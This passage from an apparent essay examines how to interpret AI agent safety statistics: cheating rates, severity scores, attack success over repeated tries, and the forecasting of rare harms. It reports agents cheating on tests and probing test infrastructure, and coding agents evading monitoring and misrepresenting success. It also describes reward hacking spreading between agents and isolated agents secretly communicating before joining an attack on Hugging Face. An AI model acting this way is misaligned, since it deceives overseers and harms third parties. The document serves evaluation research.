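The two GPT models must therefore do better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on their worst scenarios as well as on average. We can't tell from the averages how Claude Fable 5.2 would compare on its worst scenario. It could cheat in every run of one scenario and almost never in the others, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs in each. Fable would then be far safer on average but worse in its worst scenario.

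Faisal writes that Gray Swan publishes its full data for each model and each of the 11 test environments. A company whose agents will mostly manage shared storage should look at the results for that kind of work before the average.

Small differences in the average are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1% average as Fable, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

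### What the rates mean for a thousand runs

If agents cheat in 0.8% of runs, 1,000 runs would include eight with cheating on average, and at 4.1% they would include 41. These averages hold only if the work resembles the test and each scenario is equally common. How far the actual count is likely to fall from the average depends on how the runs are divided among tasks.

Suppose cheating depends entirely on the task. Every copy cheats on a faulty task, such as one with a test that no honest solution can pass, and no copy cheats on the other tasks. The table gives the chance that 1,000 runs include no cheating.

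| How the 1,000 runs are divided | No cheating, if 0.8% of tasks are faulty | No cheating, if 4.1% of tasks are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 0.03% | practically zero |
| 100 tasks, ten runs each | 45% | 1.5% |
| One task, 1,000 runs | 99.2% | 95.9% |

The expected number of cheating runs is the same in every row, but in the last row an operator would usually see none and occasionally 1,000, much like the fleet whose agents all fail together. Repeating one task many times gives a good estimate of the risk on that task but little information about the risk on other tasks.

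### The share of what?

Two tests can give very different rates because they have different denominators. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 risky "skills", packages of instructions and code that users download to extend an agent. The safest combination of model and software acted unsafely on 45 of them (17.1%), and the least safe on 52.9%.

That 17.1% applies only to risky skills. Liu and colleagues started with 175,891 skills from public marketplaces, and their filters left 1,799 candidates, or about 1%. If users picked skills at random and only those 1,799 were risky, the safest combination would act unsafely about 0.17% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because the filters may have missed risky skills, or lower, because popular skills may be safer. The 17.1% is the right figure for a user who has just installed a risky skill, but an operator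 estimating yearly incidents also needs to know how often users install one.

A measured cheating rate depends heavily on its denominator. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run individually. Without any instruction not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Dishonest passes therefore made up 15.4% of all runs and 37.1% of passes (15.4 / 41.5). Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Only the 3.4% has the same denominator as the 37.1%, and it is still about a tenth as high.

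The strictest instruction not to cheat lowered the average tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But for four models, an instruction increased cheating. The method also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. A company that relied on the average might give a model an instruction that makes it cheat more, or replace a common, mild form of cheating with a rarer and more dangerous one.

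Rates from real use avoid some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Between about 2% and 4% of sessions had at least one of the two, depending on how often they occurred together.

### Rare severe harm

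An unsafe-run rate gives a wrongly sorted list the same weight as a deleted database if both break a rule. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues also account for severity in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and on customer service for a simulated airline, running each task five times. In the airline test, another AI model judged whether the agent had changed a booking without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check or let a customer get around the rules.

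Each violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and a task with several violations gets the score of the worst. The safety score is

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

which is 1 for an agent that never breaks a rule. The newest models had markedly fewer violations, and high-severity ones were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model.

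Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency between repeated runs, robustness to technical faults and rewording, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts success. They explain that safety violations are "inherently a tail phenomenon", so averaging safety with the other qualities would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate, hard constraint.

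Keeping the score separate solves only part of the problem, because probability times average severity is itself an average. The agent in their example would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 for safety. An agent that committed a low-severity violation in 4% of runs would also score 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, so setting a minimum score could not rule out the first agent without ruling out the second. Rabanser and colleagues credit the product of probability and severity to Kaplan and Garrick, who objected to reducing risk to it.

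Their separate measure of severity can also get worse when an agent improves. Suppose an agent commits eight low-severity violations (scored 0.25 each) and two high-severity ones (scored 1 each) in 100 tasks. The average severity is (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.4. If the developer eliminates the eight low-severity violations, the average rises to 1. The combined safety score correctly rises from 0.96 to 0.98, but anyone who looked only at severity would think the agent had become more dangerous.

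The score also depends on how much weight each level of harm gets. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects users' reports of AI agents misbehaving. Of 3,607 reports, 38.1% describe minor harm, 17.1% significant harm and 3.4% severe harm, and most of the others describe negligible harm. If these three levels have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, severe cases make up 16% of the total harm. If the weights are 1, 10 and 100, severe cases make up 62%. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs they come from, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm. But they do show that rare disasters can look unimportant when severe harm counts only four times as much as minor harm.

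A separate limit on high-severity violations would be more direct than better weights, but it needs more data than these tests provide. The airline test has 26 usable tasks, each run five times, for a total of 130 runs per model. Even if no run had a high-severity violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would be about 2.3%. If the five runs of each task always gave the same result, the test would contain only 26 independent observations, and the bound would be about 11%.

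### Repeated tries

Users may care whether an agent succeeds every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, two common measures are

pass^k = the average over tasks of pₜ^k, and

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pₜ)^k.

The first is the chance that all k tries succeed, and the second is the chance that at least one does. Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly on both:

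| | Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 90% | 90% |
| All of five tries (pass^5) | 59% | 90% |
| At least one of five tries (pass@5) | 99.999% | 90% |

The second agent is more consistent, and a company could learn which tasks not to give it. But consistency isn't the same as safety. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2pₜ − 1)², which is 1 both for an agent that always succeeds and for one that always fails.

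For attacks, the equivalent of pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 2.9% chance of failing within one attempt. If every harmful request had that chance and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 25% in ten attempts and 95% in 100. If instead 2.9% of requests always worked and the rest never did, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request would still have only a 2.9% chance of producing a success.

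Estimating the success rate of a single attempt from the rate over many attempts is just as uncertain. Faisal reports a success rate of "94.3% of 15 attempts" for hidden instructions aimed at Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This presumably means that 94.3% of the attacks worked within 15 attempts, because 94.3% of 15 isn't a whole number. A single attempt could then succeed anywhere from 17% of the time, if all the attacks were equally strong, to 94%, if most always worked and the rest never did. A report should therefore give the success rate after several different numbers of attempts.

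Attackers differ too. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at all, with an average of 133 successes each. If everyone had made the average of about 1,260 attempts, each with a 2.8% chance of working, practically everyone would have succeeded. Some people probably made few attempts, and others probably found a method that worked repeatedly, so the 2.8% average describes neither group well.

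### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before millions of people use it. Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of each query and use those estimates to forecast the risk at the larger scale. If the harmful answer is a specific text, a developer can calculate its probability from the model's probabilities for each successive word, even if the text never appears in a test.

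They found that the highest probabilities, p, grow predictably with the number of queries. Each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten, −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant factor, so −ln(−ln p) rises by a roughly constant amount. A developer can therefore fit a line to the highest values of −ln(−ln p) in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If the trend continues, the forecasts are:

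| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably see nothing wrong. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues could forecast across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, the same range as from the first row to the last. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries. If someone publishes a new way to trick the model and thousands of people copy it, the forecast will be too low.

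### Choosing agents for a workflow

Many systems pass work from one agent to another, so an operator may have to choose among several chains of agents. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) describes a method for choosing the chain with the least tail risk. It represents the options as a graph in which each link is an agent and each path from start to finish is a possible chain. Each agent's loss measures how badly it breaks a requirement, for example by how close a drone comes to an obstacle. The loss of a chain is the highest loss of any agent in it.

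The aim is to minimise a quantile of that loss. If each chain has ten steps with three possible agents at each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 chains, too many to test one by one. The BucketedVaR algorithm avoids testing them all by dividing a risk budget, which is the share of runs allowed to exceed the chosen loss. For the 90% quantile, the budget is 10%. The algorithm splits the budget into small units and works forward through the graph. At each point, it keeps only the best partial chain for each amount of budget spent. It extends that chain by trying every next agent with every possible share of the remaining budget, and takes the highest loss along the chain as its estimate. By the union bound, the chance that any agent's loss exceeds this estimate is at most 10%, apart from sampling error.

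If the agents' losses are independent, the estimate is also close to the best possible. With unlimited samples and fine enough units, it is no higher than the best chain's quantile at level 1 − α + α²/2, where α is the budget. For a 10% budget, that is the 90.5% quantile instead of the 90% quantile. The algorithm can also estimate the tail average by averaging its quantiles at different budgets.

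Shabadi and Alur tested the method on simulated control tasks, including moving through 16 rooms, flying a drone past obstacles, using a robot arm and carrying boxes on limited battery power. With 10,000 samples, it chose the same chain as an exhaustive search in every task, and its quantiles were within about two percentage points of the intended level. In the 16-room task, the eight agents' shares of the budget ranged from 0% to 23%. The estimates stayed accurate for chains of up to 40 agents.

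An operator who minimises a quantile can still choose a chain with a rare but severe failure, just as the 99% quantile made the fleet whose agents all fail together look safest. Operators worried about rare disasters should therefore minimise the tail average or a stricter quantile.

The tests used policies trained by reinforcement learning, and independence is less plausible for language models. Shabadi and Alur argue that independence holds when the losses measure behaviour instead of task success. But if one language model reads a malicious instruction and passes it on, that instruction can affect the next model's behaviour too. In a separate test with artificial losses, their estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but not at 1. The union bound is too cautious at a correlation of 1, and excessive caution about some chains could lead the operator to choose the wrong one.

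### Shared mistakes

Using different models for different steps doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

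Shared blind spots matter in any system where one model checks another. Suppose an agent cheats in 4.1% of runs. A reviewer that misses 10% of the cheating would let through about four cheating runs in every 1,000. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent and misses 60%, about 25 would get through. To find out how much the reviewer misses, a company has to test it on mistakes the agent actually makes.

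### Cheating that spreads

Agents that read one another's work can copy one another's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated.

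Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. The effect of seeing a cheat also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A monitor may therefore spread cheating if it leaves rejected work where other agents can read it.

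In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. As a rough illustration, suppose seeing a cheat makes each agent 42 percentage points more likely to cheat. A cheat seen by two new agents would then cause 0.84 more on average and would tend to die out, while one seen by three would cause 1.26 more and could spread widely. The threshold between these cases, which Nagaraj and Lee derived, is one new failure per failure. The real chance per contact may be lower, because some agents in the experiment could have had several cheating neighbours. Still, the number of agents that can read each piece of work may matter as much as the rate at which agents cheat on their own.

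An unsafe-run rate measured on isolated agents does not capture this. At Gray Swan's lowest rate of 0.8%, a group of 256 independent agents would have an 87% chance of including at least one that cheats. How that cheating affects the rest of the group depends on how the agents are connected.

The share of the group that a failure reaches is a better measure of spread. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Of these, 700 (58%) joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The share of all the agents in the test may have been smaller, because the 1,200 are only those that communicated.

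Security researchers have begun to name such measures. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) lists a "Blast Radius Index" and a "Cascade Failure Probability". Like the safety rates of simulated robots, the average share affected doesn't show whether failures are spread across many groups or concentrated in a few, so a tester should also report how often a failure reaches more than, say, half of the group.

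Estimating the chance that a whole network fails requires many networks, not just many agents. If all 20,111 agents in Vaid's experiments had been in networks of 256, they would have formed only 78 full networks. Even if none of those had failed completely, the chance of complete failure could still have been almost 4%.

### When the average is the better figure

In small tests, an average is much more stable than a worst-case score. Suppose a model cheats in 4.1% of runs in each of 25 scenarios, and a tester runs each scenario five times. The worst scenario would have a measured rate of 20% about two thirds of the time and 40% or more about a third of the time, even though the true rate is the same in all of them. The highest measured rate would also tend to rise if the tester added more scenarios.

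Averages also limit the damage from a bad test. If one scenario wrongly marked every run as cheating, it would add at most four percentage points to each model's average, and the models would probably keep roughly the same order. But every model's worst-scenario rate would be 100%, so ranking the models by that rate would be useless. Such errors are common. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the airline test's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Nearly every model had a better safety score on those 26 tasks than on the full set.

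The average also takes little enough testing for Gray Swan to compare 20 models on the same tasks. A tester can use it for a first ranking and then run each model's worst few scenarios again, perhaps 100 times each. The tester should score the new runs separately, because those scenarios were chosen for their bad first results. A scenario that showed a 40% rate by chance would usually fall below 10% in the new runs, while a real 40% rate would still be obvious. If the rate stayed high, the tester could inspect the task to find out whether the model or the test caused it.
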